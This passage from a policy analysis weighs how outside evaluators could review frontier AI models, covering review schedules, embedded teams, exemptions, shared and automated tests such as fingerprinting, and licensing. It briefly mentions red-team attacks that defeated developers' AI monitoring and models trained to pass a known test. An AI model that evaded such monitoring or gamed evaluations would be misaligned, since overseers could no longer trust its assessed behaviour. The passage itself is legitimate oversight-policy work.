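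The drawback is that a new model may reach the public before an outsider has looked at it. With reviews every six months and a major release every 110 days, one or two models would come out between reviews. The evaluator also loses some influence, because a company that has already launched a product has more reason to defend it. Brundage and colleagues want extra reviews after major releases, which would help. A law could limit the number of extra reviews by requiring one only when a model's dangerous abilities had clearly increased.

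Evaluators embedded with a developer during training can find a problem months before launch, when the developer can still fix it easily. They also cover the period that METR worries about. But embedding uses far more people. A permanent team of six at each of six developers would take 36 evaluators, about as many people as METR employs. Results from an early version may also stop being true as training continues, so someone would still have to test the finished model.

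Evaluators could visit at a few agreed times instead of staying all year. This would require fewer evaluators, but a developer would know when they were coming and could do its riskiest work between visits.

**Exemptions for similar models.** Exempting models that are similar to earlier ones, as the EU's Code of Practice does, is the easiest way to save evaluators' time, but the developer may overlook a change that its benchmarks don't measure. An evaluator could check the developer's comparison in a few days. A stricter law could also require that outsiders had tested the earlier model.

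**Shared and automated tests.** Evaluators could build a test once and run it on every developer's models. Brundage and colleagues cite a precedent from July 2025, when Singapore, Japan, Britain, several other governments and the European Commission announced a joint exercise to evaluate AI agents. They also expect frontier auditing to depend heavily on automation, because it has to grow much faster than financial auditing did.

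Automation is particularly good at detecting changes. Brundage and colleagues mention an early project called stampr-AI, which checks whether the model behind a public interface still has the same "fingerprint". An evaluator could run this check every day and involve people only when the fingerprint had changed.

But if every evaluator uses the same test, they will all miss the same problems, and developers can train their models to pass that one test. Automated tests also mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of. METR's successful attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring each took skilled people three weeks, and giving up that kind of work to save time would be risky. If evaluators use AI to do it instead, they should not rely only on a model from the developer they are assessing.

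Licensing and public funding change the supply of evaluators. Public or pooled money could pay for training and for the spare capacity that keeps queues short, and the sums are modest. At $800,000 a person, 38 evaluators would cost about $30 million a year, or $5 million for each of the six developers. Government agencies that hired evaluators themselves would have to match private salaries, and few can.

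Licensing evaluators would help keep out incompetent firms attracted by a profitable new market. It would also reduce the number of evaluators at first, as the EU found with medical devices, and might favour big companies that are good at paperwork. A legislature could give provisional licences to evaluators with a published record, inspect their first few assessments, and stagger the developers' deadlines over a year. If there still weren't enough evaluators, it would be better to begin with periodic reviews of the few most capable developers than to require a test of every release and keep postponing the requirement.
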